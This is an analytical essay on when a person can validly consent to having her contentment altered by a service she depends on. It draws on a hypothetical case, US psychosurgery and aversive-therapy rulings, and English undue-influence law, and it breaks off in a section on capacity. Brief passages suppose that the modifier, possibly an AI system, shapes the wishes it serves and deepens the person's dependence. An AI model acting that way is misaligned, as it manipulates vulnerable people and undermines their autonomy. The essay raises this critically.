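# Consent to having one's own contentment altered by a system one depends on

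## What valid consent requires, and why this case strains it

Drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain and sustained conversation can change how contented a person is and sometimes what the person wants. Medical ethics generally requires doctors to get a competent adult's consent before making such changes, and philosophers and courts have worked out in some detail when consent is valid. The question is less settled when whoever makes the change also supplies something the person cannot easily do without, such as medicine, money or company. Contentment here means a person's lasting mood and satisfaction with life, not what the person values. The modifier is the person, institution or machine that makes the change, and dependence means needing the modifier for something important that is hard or impossible to get elsewhere.

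In a hypothetical case, Joan is fifty-eight, lives alone and has had low mood for most of her adult life. One service renews her prescriptions, manages her money and talks with her every day; on many days she talks to nobody else. The service offers to raise her contentment and to keep adjusting it from then on. It makes no threat, but it doesn't say what would happen to the prescriptions, the money and the conversation if she declined. Joan agrees. Some months later her mood is better, the adjustments continue, and she says she is glad. The service could use medication, an implanted stimulator or the daily conversation itself. The case leaves the method open because it matters for some questions about her consent and hardly at all for others.

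### What consent does

Consent changes what one person may do to another. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared it to magic because a person can make a barrier to someone else's action disappear with a nod. Her book review *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* gives everyday examples, such as consent turning a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a football game. The bodily movements may be the same either way, but consent determines whether anyone has been wronged. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, calls consent morally valid when it makes otherwise impermissible conduct permissible. Her example is a haircut, which wrongs a person who has not agreed to it. This report uses "valid consent" in the same sense.

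Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, explains consent as the waiver of a right. A patient has a claim against other people that they keep needles out of her arm, and she has the power to waive it. When she consents to an injection, she waives the claim for that injection. A doctor who injects her without consent infringes her claim, even if the injection does her no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a capable adult without adequate consent is impermissible even if it would help her, her physicians recommend it, and she had agreed to it several times before changing her mind. The exception is severe danger to third parties.

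A waiver only removes one objection to an act and does not oblige anyone to perform it. Pugh notes that a doctor may refuse to treat a patient who has validly consented if the treatment would harm others or if a fair system of allocation does not provide for it. The law of England and Wales goes further and does not accept consent as a defence to every kind of bodily harm, though it does accept it for proper medical treatment. Sun points out that acting on someone's body without consent is generally wrong, whereas holding back after consent is not wrong in the same way. Joan's service could therefore have declined to go ahead after she said yes, and any doubt about the quality of her consent would have been a reason to decline.

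### The conditions

On the standard account in bioethics, which Pugh takes from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, a person gives informed consent by authorising an act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. In a case like Joan's, this amounts to five conditions.

She needs capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. Capacity is judged separately for each decision, so a long history of low mood does not settle the question by itself. She must also actually understand what she is agreeing to. Beauchamp and his co-author James Childress require substantial rather than complete understanding, and they regard certain topics as typically essential: the diagnosis and prognosis, the nature and purpose of the intervention, the alternatives, the risks and benefits, and the recommendation. How much she needs to understand depends on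 the stakes. Sun compares a surgeon with a hairdresser, whose clients need to know very different amounts.

Consent is voluntary when it is free from pressures that would invalidate it, such as threats, deception, manipulation and undue influence. Undue influence means getting someone's agreement by misusing their trust or dependence, without threatening them.

Consent also has a definite scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to another's action under a certain description. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not consented to being touched for another purpose. Bioethicists usually object to general consent to whatever the physician thinks appropriate, but since 2018 United States regulations have let people who give blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial. Joan's agreement is uncomfortably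 close to general consent, because "Raise my contentment and keep adjusting it" specifies a result but not the method, the amount or a stopping date.

The last condition is the power to withdraw consent, which Sun argues nobody can sign away when the consent concerns their body. Some regulators already treat this power as most urgent when a person depends on whoever is making the change, as workers depend on employers for wages. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which 194 member states adopted in November 2025, calls for workers to opt in individually to any neurotechnology at work and to be able to opt out at any time. The Recommendation is guidance for national law and does not directly bind employers.

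How a judge should apply these conditions depends partly on which kind of consent is in question. Pugh, again following Faden and Beauchamp, separates consent as a person's own authorisation from consent as an institution's rules define it. A person can give one without the other. A mature sixteen-year-old may authorise an operation in the full moral sense while the hospital's rules give her signature no effect, and an adult may sign a correctly completed form without understanding what it was for. A record that Joan pressed "agree" is evidence about institutional consent.

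The other complication is whether consent that fails a condition still has any moral effect. The philosopher John Kleinig compares invalid consent to an invalid vote, which is not a vote. Pugh accepts this for coerced agreement but not for every kind of invalid consent, because mere assent can still make some moral difference. For example, it is easier to justify treating a patient who lacks capacity if the patient goes along with the treatment than if the patient resists. So even if Joan's consent is invalid, the service may not have done something as bad as altering her over her protests.

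Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree required varies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent needs to be more robust when the intervention is riskier, has a greater impact, turns on more contested values, or touches a more private part of the body, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. Joan's case rates high on most of these factors. The change affects her whole outlook, people disagree about how contented one ought to be, and no one but the service can see what it is doing. Only the medical risk depends on how the change is made, because an implant requires surgery and a conversation does not.

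### Symptoms, moods and values

"Changing how a person feels" can refer to at least three different targets. Deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver adjustable current to the brain, illustrates two of them. When doctors use DBS to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, the target is a symptom. Pugh (2020) points out in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that the experimental psychiatric uses may instead aim to change emotions and dispositions, because a disturbance in these may underlie the disorder. The target can then be a mood, which is also what Joan's service has offered to change.

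The clearest example for the third target, a value, is imaginary. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for a million dollars, because he is still a pacifist when he decides and can see that people would die.

Values matter here because people use them to judge an intervention. Pugh's book describes a patient, Joe, who must choose between two painkillers after an operation on his diaphragm. An epidural would work considerably better, and good pain relief protects him from a lung collapse that could lead to fatal pneumonia, but the epidural carries a very small risk of spinal cord damage. The other drug has no such risk. An anaesthetist would recommend the epidural, but if Joe is a professional athlete who thinks life in a wheelchair would not be worth living, he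 may rationally choose the other drug on the same facts. Relieving a symptom or a mood can leave a person's values unchanged, but suppose that one of the two drugs also made Joe care less about sport. He could reject it today because of what he cares about now. Once he had taken it, that reason would have lost its force, and he would find little to regret.

In practice, an intervention aimed at one target can affect another. Some Parkinson's patients who had stimulation for their movements became hypersexual, and others reported more apathy. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a sixty-year-old patient who developed a sudden and distinct preference for Cash's music after stimulation of a region involved in reward. A taste in music is not the kind of value Gandhi had at stake, but this was a specific change in what the patient liked, not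 just a lift in mood. One patient cannot show how often this happens. Pugh's paper on personality change also reports a criticism by Frederic Gilbert and colleagues that ethicists have claimed more than the thin clinical evidence supports, and it notes that disease progression or the strain of adjusting to better health could account for some of the changes. The evidence therefore supports watching for the possibility that altering Joan's mood has also changed what she wants, without assuming that it has.

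The altered Joan, who is glad, is still the same person who agreed to the change. Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which concerns whether the same individual still exists, from narrative identity, which concerns who that individual is: her characteristic beliefs, desires and commitments. Pugh argues that DBS is very unlikely to threaten numerical identity. Even on Derek Parfit's psychological theory, numerical identity is lost only if a person keeps fewer than half of the day-to-day connections of memory, intention and belief that hold in nearly every actual life. Changes in Joan's outlook can still matter a great deal, because they are changes in who she is.

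### Reversible, permanent and continuing changes

A doctor can turn a brain stimulator down or off, and its effects then largely subside, but a surgeon cannot restore brain tissue once it is destroyed. A permanent change raises the stakes, so the patient needs to understand it better before consenting. Conversation fits neither case well, because beliefs formed over months of talk do not vanish when the talking stops, although other conversations may shift them again. Even a fully reversible device gives limited protection if the person who would have to turn it off, or ask a doctor to, no longer wants to.

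It also matters whether the change happens once or continues. The unaltered person decides on a single change, but when changes are repeated, someone already affected by the earlier ones makes every decision after the first. In the second half of Alexander's story, Gandhi, who has refused the murder pill, accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, since at 99% he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. On reflection, he might take as many as five. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth is at 95%, minds violence slightly less, and is comfortable with another five. If each later Gandhi accepts that much further drift, he eventually becomes the killer he originally refused to become. This can happen without a threat, a lie or a misunderstanding at any step.

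In the story, each dose shifts the value in question, but Joan's adjustments may not have that effect. If the system worked like a thermostat, holding her mood at a level she chose at the outset, its adjustments would continue without accumulating, but her agreement did not specify a level.

### Where the two difficulties meet

Joan depends on the service that is asking for her consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a close parallel, in which a practitioner invites her own patient into a study she is running, and the patient privately fears that his care will suffer if he refuses. If his fear is well founded, the norm has been to treat his consent as invalid. Even if the practitioner did nothing to cause the fear, many doubt that his consent is voluntary, given the uncertainty and the unequal power between them. Joan is in much the same position, because the service has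 not told her what she might lose by refusing.

However, dependence does not automatically cancel consent. Rees and Ichikawa, in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, agree that predatory relations between professors and students or employers and employees are wrong, but resist the view that they are always non-consensual. Applied to Joan, their position allows that she validly consented and that the service still wronged her by using its place in her life to make the offer. This usefully corrects the habit of basing the whole moral assessment on consent, and it avoids treating every dependent adult's consent as meaningless.

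The other difficulty is that the change itself may cause Joan to approve of it. Pugh argues that parents who alter a child's prospects cannot justify it by presuming that the child will later consent, because the values behind the later endorsement may themselves depend on whether the parents intervened. The child may grow up to approve of the intervention, but might have grown up with different values and been equally glad if the parents had refrained. Unlike a child, Joan had settled values before the service made its offer, and a judge can consult them. But her gladness now comes from a mood that the service has raised and continues to adjust, so it is at least partly a product of the change it is supposed to justify.

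Either difficulty alone would be easier to manage. When someone may have agreed under pressure, one natural check is to ask again once the pressure has gone, but Joan still needs her prescriptions, and she has changed since she agreed. When someone's approval may be an effect of treatment, outsiders who knew her before can help by telling her what they notice, but Joan's main source of conversation is the service. The change could also deepen her dependence, because a more contented Joan may feel less need to find other company or take back control of her money.

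### The order of the questions

*Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements* reproduces Beauchamp and Childress's list of the elements of consent, which starts with competence and voluntariness as preconditions, then covers disclosure, recommendation and understanding, and ends with decision and authorisation. This order suggests where to begin with Joan's case. A judge has reason to ask first whether she was free to refuse, since no explanation, however good, would make her consent valid if she could not realistically refuse. The next question is whether she was able to understand a change of this sort, and did. Because her mood affects her judgment both before and after the change, the judge must then decide which state she should be in when someone asks her. What she says afterwards should be considered only then, as its weight depends on all of these answers. The judge can then ask whether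 the modifier treated her or manipulated her and, if it is an AI system, whether it has been shaping the wishes it serves. The last question is the practical one of what process the service should have followed and what way out it should have left her.

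## Deciding whether the person was free to refuse

In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), three judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court had to decide whether a man could validly consent to experimental brain surgery when the state mental health system that proposed it also kept him locked up. He depended on the system that would alter him far more than Joan depends on hers. But nobody had threatened him and he said he wanted the operation, so the judges had to explain why his willing consent might still be invalid.

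### John Doe and the aggression study

The year before, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, two doctors at a state psychiatric clinic, had proposed a study of "uncontrollable aggression" in 24 men whom Michigan held as "criminal sexual psychopaths". They planned to compare surgery on the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and anger, with cyproterone acetate, a drug that blocks male hormones. They wanted to know whether either would control aggression inside an institution and give the men lasting relief. The state legislature paid for the study. They found only one patient who met their criteria for surgery and decided to go ahead with him alone.

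The court called him John Doe. Prosecutors charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse at a hospital where he was a patient, and in January 1955, when he was 18, a county court committed him to Ionia State Hospital without a trial. He had spent more than 17 years there when the state transferred him to the clinic in November 1972.

Doe had signed a consent form in October, applying to become a research subject because conventional treatment had not enabled him to control his outbursts of rage. Surgeons would place fine wires in his brain to record its activity, then pass weak currents through them to look for points that triggered violence or unlawful sexual behaviour. If the current made him want to attack someone, enough people would be there to hold him. If the doctors found a small abnormal area they would destroy it, and if they found a larger one he agreed to its removal.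 The form was fairly frank about the risks, which it listed as infection, bleeding, paralysis, trouble with speech and thinking, and possible death. Its claim about his outbursts is more doubtful. Slovenko, in *Psychosurgery*, reports that Doe had shown no violent outbursts during his confinement, though he felt that he had a problem with self-control.

Doe's parents signed too, but later testified that they had agreed only to the wires. Rodin also set up two three-person committees, and both approved. One reviewed the science. The other reviewed Doe's consent, and its members were Slovenko (a professor of law and psychiatry), a Catholic priest and an accountant.

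The surgeons planned to insert the wires around 15 January 1973. Early that month a legal services lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard of the plan, told the *Detroit Free Press*, and sued without having met Doe. The publicity led the state to abandon the project, but the judges continued the case because the state could still revive it. In March they ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and they later ordered his release. In July they held that a patient whom the state detains against his will cannot give legally adequate consent to experimental brain surgery meant to change his behaviour.

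### The judges' reasoning

The judges required consent to be competent, knowing and voluntary. They took these requirements from the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that came out of the 1947 trial of Nazi doctors.

On competence, the judges accepted that a detained patient might be intelligent enough to follow an explanation, and the study required an IQ of at least 80. But they thought that long confinement damages a patient's ability to weigh what he is told. Staff make most decisions for patients, and Doe testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. Institutional life also tends to strip people of whatever supports their sense of their own worth, and with it their sense that their body and mind are worth protecting. A man in that condition may fully understand a risk to his brain and still give it less weight than he would have outside.

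The judges dealt with knowledge more briefly. They thought nobody could give knowing consent to this operation because doctors understood so little about the amygdala and behaviour.

The ruling's discussion of voluntariness contains most of what applies to other kinds of dependence. The judges began with the fact that a man detained for an unknown time wants most of all to get out, and the staff controlled whether he could. The staff also controlled small things that had come to matter enormously, such as a lamp in his room or permission to go on a picnic with his family. Doe therefore had reason to please them in everything, and he had agreed to the surgery partly to show that he was cooperative. Even the head of the state's Department of Mental Health testified that detained patients tend to tell doctors what they think the doctors want to hear. A psychiatrist, Andrew Watson, hesitated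 to use the word "coercion" because it implies intent, and preferred a severe "pressure to accede". The judges concluded that patients in this position cannot reason as equals with the people who propose the operation.

Doe's yes might therefore have expressed a wish for surgery, a wish for freedom or a habit of compliance, and no one could tell which. The judges sometimes wrote as if a detained patient could not give valid consent. Their more careful claim was that nobody could establish competence, knowledge and voluntariness reliably enough to justify so invasive a procedure. That claim is about evidence, which explains why they limited the ruling. Detained patients could still consent to accepted brain operations, and perhaps to this one if it stopped being experimental and suitable review existed.

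The judges also gave constitutional grounds. They reasoned that freedom of speech must protect the power to generate ideas, and that privacy must protect the mind. *The Devil's Advocate*, a sceptical column in a psychiatric journal, replied that this principle would reach much too far, because medication, psychotherapy, education and advertising also intrude on people's mental processes. The objection has force for alterations made through conversation, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary talk under such a broad principle, but it does not affect the argument about voluntariness.

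### Is every patient under pressure?

Counsel for the two doctors argued that a competent doctor can get almost any patient to consent to almost anything, and that everyone in a hospital is under duress. If such pressure invalidated consent, hardly any consent would be valid. The Wayne County Circuit Court replied that if free patients could not truly consent to routine surgery, detained patients certainly could not consent to experimental surgery. The judges also rejected the premise, since the law had long accepted consent to ordinary operations, even from people in institutions.

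This reply does not answer everything the defence proposed. *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a comment in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, quotes the defence brief, which asked the court to assess each consent individually, by what the doctor said and did, to which patient, in what circumstances and for what purpose. That method is reasonable, but the judges treated it as an attack on informed consent as such. The facts of the case gave them a better answer. Two committees had already reviewed Doe individually and approved, and one of them had considered only his consent. Yet within months he was saying he had agreed in order to look cooperative. An individual inquiry depends on the patient's answers, and a patient who is afraid to refuse the doctor may be just as afraid to tell a committee so.

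The N.Y.U. comment makes a sharper criticism of the finding on competence. The judges defined competence as the ability to understand the procedure and its risks rationally, and they had no evidence that Doe lacked it. According to the comment, confinement reduces the ability to choose voluntarily rather than competence. The distinction matters because if dependence destroyed capacity, someone else would have to make many kinds of decisions for the dependent person, whereas a defect in voluntariness can sometimes be cured by changing the circumstances in which someone asks for consent.

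The finding on knowledge has a similar flaw. If doctors knew too little about the operation for Doe to consent, they knew too little for anyone to consent. According to the comment, Doe's lawyers responded to this problem by arguing that the operation was at the limit of what the law permits in experiments, and that consent from detained patients was at the limit of what it accepts as voluntary. They argued that either doubt might be tolerable alone, but not both together.

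### Does the ruling take away a choice?

The ruling stopped detained adults from volunteering for experimental brain surgery, though free adults in principle still could. Some detained people resent this kind of protection. When Pennsylvania banned research on prisoners, 96 of the 175 inmates at one prison protested, saying the experiments had not harmed them and had helped them pay court costs and fines. The N.Y.U. comment that reports the protest also cites a study in which 66% of prisoners were willing to volunteer for malaria research, against 7.5% of firemen and police officers and none of the professionals interviewed. Prisoners plainly wanted the opportunity, but commentators usually attributed this to money, boredom and the hope of parole, all of which confinement makes more pressing.

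A ban does the least harm when what it forbids has little value or when the person's other options improve. Both were true for Doe, because the judges found no scientific basis for expecting the surgery to help him and ordered his release. The same ruling would have taken away an option from a man who stayed confined and whom the surgery might have helped, and given him nothing in return.

The defence also noted that, shortly after the suit began, 13 of the other 23 men under consideration wrote to Kaimowitz that they preferred not to be asked to volunteer. It argued that if these men could refuse, the pressure at Ionia could not have been so great. The judges answered that they knew nothing about the circumstances in which the men had written, and that there was no sign that anyone had sought their consent. They added that the letter was irrelevant to whether the men could consent to something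 the law did not let them consent to, but that reply assumes the point in dispute.

The first answer is stronger, and the details Slovenko gives support it. The men wrote to an outside lawyer who was already suing the hospital system, which is much easier than saying no to a doctor who may one day recommend your release. They also asked to be spared the question rather than simply declining, and a person might do this because refusing has bad consequences. Some of them may only have found the idea repellent. Ten men wrote nothing, and no one can infer anything from their silence.

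Doe's answers changed with his situation. On 12 January, while he waited in the clinic for the wires, he told Slovenko that he would seek the surgery even if he were not confined, provided that tests showed it would help. He denied that it was a way to obtain his release but called it "a step". He said much the same on local television. Then the state cancelled the operation and the judges ruled his detention unlawful. According to Slovenko, when the judges ordered his release, Doe said that no one had pressed him and that he had consented in order to show he was cooperative and improve his chances of getting out. He had since read articles and a book about psychosurgery, understood more of the risks, and no longer wanted the surgery.

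In a footnote, the Wayne County Circuit Court invited readers to compare Doe's withdrawal of consent with his January answers, as evidence of how confinement had affected those answers. The comparison only partly supports the court, because by the time Doe changed his mind he had gained information as well as the prospect of freedom, and the operation was no longer on offer. (The opinion is inconsistent about when he withdrew, with one footnote placing it during the trial and another after his return to the community.) The reversal cannot show how much of his earlier consent came from being locked up and how much from not knowing enough. His own account of his motive is better evidence, though after 17 years of giving officials agreeable answers, he may have been doing so again.

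### Withdrawal and outside review

Two other American courts faced similar dependence in the same decade and did not simply forbid the treatment. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973), which concerned inmates of a secure medical facility in Iowa. Staff injected inmates with apomorphine, which causes vomiting for fifteen minutes to an hour, when they broke the rules of their behaviour programme by swearing, lying, talking or not getting up. A nurse could give the injection on another inmate's report, without a doctor's specific approval. Some inmates had not consented in writing, and those who had consented could not withdraw their consent.

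The judges held that giving the injections to unwilling inmates was cruel and unusual punishment, whatever the staff called it. They accepted that an inmate could consent, but required the consent to be in writing, with a doctor's certificate that he understood it and was competent to give it. He could revoke it at any time, and staff had to give him a revocation form as soon as he told any of them that he wanted to stop. A doctor had to authorise each injection separately, based on what professional staff had themselves observed.

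A right to withdraw consent works better for injections than for brain surgery because a man who regrets the first injection can refuse the second. Consent that survives repeated and easy chances to withdraw is also better evidence of a free choice than a single signature. But an inmate who agreed in order to please the staff has the same reason not to withdraw. The right fully protects dependent people only if they can use it without losing anything they need.

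In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), the California Court of Appeal considered outside review. A state law required three physicians to examine a patient and agree unanimously with the treating doctor before psychosurgery. The law set similar rules for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass a current through the brain to induce a seizure, chiefly to relieve severe depression. Two patients who wanted these treatments and several doctors challenged the law.

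The judges relied on the Michigan ruling but reached a different conclusion. Because no one can adequately confirm that a detained patient's consent is voluntary, they reasoned, the state must either forbid psychosurgery for such patients or let someone else decide, and it may choose the latter. They also allowed the committee to review psychosurgery for competent patients who had consented voluntarily, since the surgery was experimental and irreversible and the treating doctor might not judge the patient's consent objectively. For ECT, they held that once a committee had confirmed that a patient was competent and was choosing voluntarily, it should not decide whether she had the treatment. The judges struck down the sections as a whole, partly because the wording was vague.

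They also distrusted the label "voluntary", which they thought often meant only that the patient had not formally protested against going into hospital. The N.Y.U. comment had made a related point about Michigan's strict line between voluntary and involuntary patients. Most states let hospitals apply to detain a patient who had come in voluntarily, so even someone with a legal right to leave could fear the consequences of trying. Legal status is therefore a poor substitute for asking what the person stands to lose, even for Joan, who is legally entirely free.

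### Threats, offers and baselines

Nobody told Doe that he would stay locked up if he refused. But suppose someone had told him that he could go home if he agreed. Philosophers decide whether such a proposal is a threat or an offer by comparing it with a baseline, which on Robert Nozick's account is the normal and expected course of events. A threat leaves a person below the baseline if he refuses, while an offer leaves him at the baseline if he refuses and above it if he accepts.

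"Expected" can mean either what would in fact happen or what ought to happen, and these can differ. In Nozick's example, a slave-owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something the owner wants. This is an offer when compared with what would have happened, but a threat when compared with what the slave is owed. Alan Wertheimer's theory uses what the person is owed. In his view, a proposal coerces someone only if refusing would leave the person worse off than he has a right to be and he has no reasonable alternative to giving in.

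The test gives clear results in simple cases. Suppose a man is lawfully serving a fair five-year sentence, and the state proposes to release him after three years if he takes a drug that lowers his libido. If he refuses, he serves the five years that the state was entitled to impose, so the proposal is an offer. If judges had begun handing down seven-year sentences to have two years to bargain with, the same proposal would be a threat.

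The baseline test would have classed Doe's case as a threat, because the judges later ruled that Michigan had no right to hold him. But no court had settled that question in October 1972, so the test can depend on a dispute about entitlements that neither the patient nor the doctor can resolve at the time. The test also applies only to proposals, and Doe never received one about his release; he inferred for himself that consenting would affect it.

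### Treatment in return for release

Courts in several countries openly offer treatment in place of some or all of a prison sentence. D'Hotman, Pugh and Douglas (2018), in *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?*, report that Australian judges have made this offer to heroin users for about 40 years, often with methadone, which prevents withdrawal and blocks the effects of heroin. *The various faces of vulnerability* describes interventions that might follow, including antidepressants for impulsive aggression and a weak electrical current applied to the head, which reduced self-reported aggression in one study of a forensic population.

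The most common objection is that imprisonment is so bad an alternative that nobody could choose freely. *Anti-Libidinal Interventions in Sex Offenders* quotes Kari Vanderzyl, who calls the offer of castration instead of a long sentence inherently coercive, and William Green argues similarly about drugs that suppress sexual drive. But a terrible alternative cannot by itself invalidate consent, since a cancer patient whose only alternative to an operation is death can validly consent to it. The difference, if there is one, is that the state controls the imprisonment, while the surgeon did not cause the cancer. The objection therefore depends on whether the state is entitled to keep the person in prison.

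Bomann-Larsen (2011), in *Voluntary Rehabilitation?*, accepts that an offender's circumstances are coercive but argues that his consent can still be valid on two conditions. He must have the authority to consent, and whoever makes the offer must stand in the right relation to him to make it. For example, a wife may tell her husband that she will stay if he stops gambling, but nobody else may appropriately say that. Offenders answer to the state for the crimes of which it has convicted them, so on her view the state may offer only treatment aimed at that behaviour. In Joan's case, the question is whether a service that renews prescriptions and pays bills has any standing to make offers about how content she should be.

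Ryberg and Petersen (2011), in *Neurotechnological Behavioural Treatment of Criminal Offenders*, find both steps of Bomann-Larsen's argument weak. They say that if the state's job is to prevent crime, it is hard to see why it may offer to treat the tendency behind a past offence but not the tendency behind a different, equally likely future one. They also doubt that any offer is wrong in itself. Bomann-Larsen's clearest example is someone who will pay for a dying child's medical care only in return for sex with the parent. Ryberg and Petersen think this appals us mainly because the person could pay without demanding anything in return. They add that if, in some contrived situation, making the offer were the only way to save the child, it might be wrong not to make it.

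Their explanation is more useful to a judge than the idea of standing, because standing is vague, while a judge can check whether the modifier could have supplied the needed thing without attaching a condition. The state can usually say that it could not have released an offender early without one, at least if the sentence was just. A service that has renewed Joan's prescriptions for years could keep renewing them.

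D'Hotman and colleagues doubt that offering offenders methadone invalidates their consent, but their argument assumes that it does. Even then, they argue, courts could justifiably impose methadone, because it benefits the offender, prevents crimes against other people and restricts his freedom less than prison, which courts already impose without consent. In one Australian analysis they cite, every 100 people enrolled for a year meant 57 fewer break-ins. This argument doesn't apply to Joan. She has committed no crime and her low mood endangers nobody, so if her consent is invalid, nothing else can justify altering her mood.

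### Influence without threats

Joan's service made no threat and attached no condition, so it passes the baseline test. Kiener (2023) proposes judging voluntariness by whether the process through which one person obtained another's consent meets principles of justification between the two of them. English judges have looked at this process for two centuries in cases about money and property, asking how the person's intention came about. If someone produced it by unacceptable means, such as misusing the person's trust, the agreement does not stand, even if no one made a threat.

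The leading modern authority, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), dealt with eight cases in which a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, explained that one person may have so much influence over another that the other goes along with a proposal without any persuasion. Such influence typically comes from trust, but it can also come from dependence or vulnerability. It is "undue" only if the person who has it misuses it, typically by putting their own interests first. The victim need not end up worse off, though people seldom go to court over a transaction that has done them no harm.

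Misuse of influence is hard to prove when nothing was said, so courts sometimes presume it. The complainant normally has to prove her case. But if she shows that she trusted the other party to look after her affairs, or was under their sway, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court will infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. In a few relationships, including doctor and patient, the law treats the influence as certain, so she doesn't have to prove it. She must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls observed that courts would otherwise have to suspect every child's Christmas present to a parent and every patient's agreement to pay a reasonable bill. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

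The Wayne County Circuit Court pointed to the law of undue influence as a model but went further than that law does. A presumption of undue influence requires the party altering the person's contentment to prove that she consented freely, whereas the Michigan court ruled out consent entirely. For most kinds of dependence, the presumption seems better because it leaves the choice with the dependent person and does not require her to prove what happened inside a relationship that the other party controls.

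Extending the presumption from mortgages to changes in mood is an analogy, not settled law, but Joan's case fits it fairly well. She relies on the service for her medicine and her money, so the influence is easy to show. It is less obvious that the transaction calls for an explanation. Joan has felt low for most of her life, which is an excellent ordinary reason to want to feel better, and a court would hardly question her agreement to a three-month course of treatment. An agreement that lets her provider keep adjusting her indefinitely, to a level nobody has specified, is harder to account for by her own interests, and the service should have to explain it.

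A court that finds undue influence can set the mortgage aside and restore the wife's share of the house, but it has no comparable way to restore a brain after surgery or beliefs after months of conversation. The California Court of Appeal made the same point when it called damages totally inadequate as a remedy for psychosurgery. A modifier therefore needs to be able to show, before the change begins, that the person is free to refuse.

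### When independent advice helps

The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person took independent advice, but advice is not always enough. The House of Lords recognised that someone may understand a transaction completely and still agree to it under another person's influence. The advice counts only if it had what Lord Nicholls called "an emancipating effect", which the court decides on all the evidence. In Doe's case, explaining the amygdala to him might have remedied his ignorance, but the hospital would still have controlled his lamp.

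The judges said that a solicitor should meet a wife in this position face to face without her husband, explain in plain language what she is signing and how badly it could turn out, and tell her clearly that the decision is hers alone. He should then ask whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer him to negotiate the terms. He need not approve of her choice, because competent adults may make unwise ones, but he should refuse to act if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

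To keep costs down, the judges let the wife's solicitor also act for her husband, if the solicitor is satisfied that there is no conflict and that this is in her interests. They could compromise on independence because they were mainly deciding what a bank must do to rely on her signature, and the bank had exerted no influence over her. In Joan's case, the service that has influence over her is also the party that wants to rely on her agreement, so the reasons for a cheap and limited safeguard do not apply.

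Another practical question is when these precautions should be required. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a couple took out a joint loan of £384,000, of which £39,500 was to pay off the man's own debts. The trial judge found that he had unduly influenced her, but three courts held that the bank had no need to take precautions, because the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a lender must take precautions whenever more than a trivial part of such a loan visibly goes to pay one partner's debts. The risk varies between relationships and a lender cannot measure it, so the rule has to depend on facts visible in the transaction itself. The best reply to the case-by-case method that the Michigan defence wanted is that a simple rule can determine when to look closely, and that closer look can then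 be case by case. For alterations of mood, the visible fact could be that the modifier also supplies the person's medicine, money or main companionship.

### Questions a judge can put

The judge can begin by asking what the person would lose by refusing. For each thing the modifier supplies, the judge can ask what would have happened to it after a refusal and what the person believed would happen, since a groundless fear can produce a yes as easily as a justified one. Joan's service could have promised in one sentence, before it asked, that her prescriptions, her money and the daily conversation would continue whatever she answered. Its failure to do so counts against it. The judge should also ask again later, because an alteration can give the person more to lose by refusing, for instance if stopping it would cause withdrawal symptoms.

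It also matters whether anyone else could supply these things. Only the state could let Doe out. Joan could probably find another doctor within weeks to renew her prescriptions, and a bank or a relative could take over her bills. Company is harder to replace, and it may be what she is least willing to admit she was afraid of losing.

A judge should then find out who gains. Rodin and Gottlieb stood to gain a research subject when they had found only one. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* discusses the view that offering an offender a shorter sentence unduly influences him unless the treatment also benefits him medically, and objects that the benefit need not be medical. Either way, a proposal that benefits only other people deserves more suspicion. Joan does benefit, if her better mood is real. But the service may also benefit if a more contented Joan looks for less company elsewhere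 and leaves her money where it is. A judge would want to know whether anyone there had counted on that when they designed the offer.

Whether Joan was free to refuse also depends on who advised her. Doe had two committees, but the investigator who wanted to operate had set up both. As far as anyone can tell, Joan heard about the alteration only from the service. An independent adviser, talking to her without the service listening, could have asked whether she wanted the change. If she did, the adviser could have asked the service to fix the level of the change and set a date to stop it.

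## Deciding whether the person could understand the change

Even if the service had left Joan entirely free to refuse, she might have agreed to something she did not understand. Her low mood might have impaired her judgment, which is a question of capacity that doctors have ways of assessing. And perhaps nobody, however clear-headed, can understand such a change before going through it.

### How doctors assess capacity

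Many assessments follow a model by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, which Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) describe in their review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*. The patient must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to her, and reason with it when comparing her options. Appreciation is the least obvious of these abilities. A patient who can repeat that a drug helps six people in ten has understood the figure, but she does not appreciate it if nothing could persuade her that she might be one of the six.

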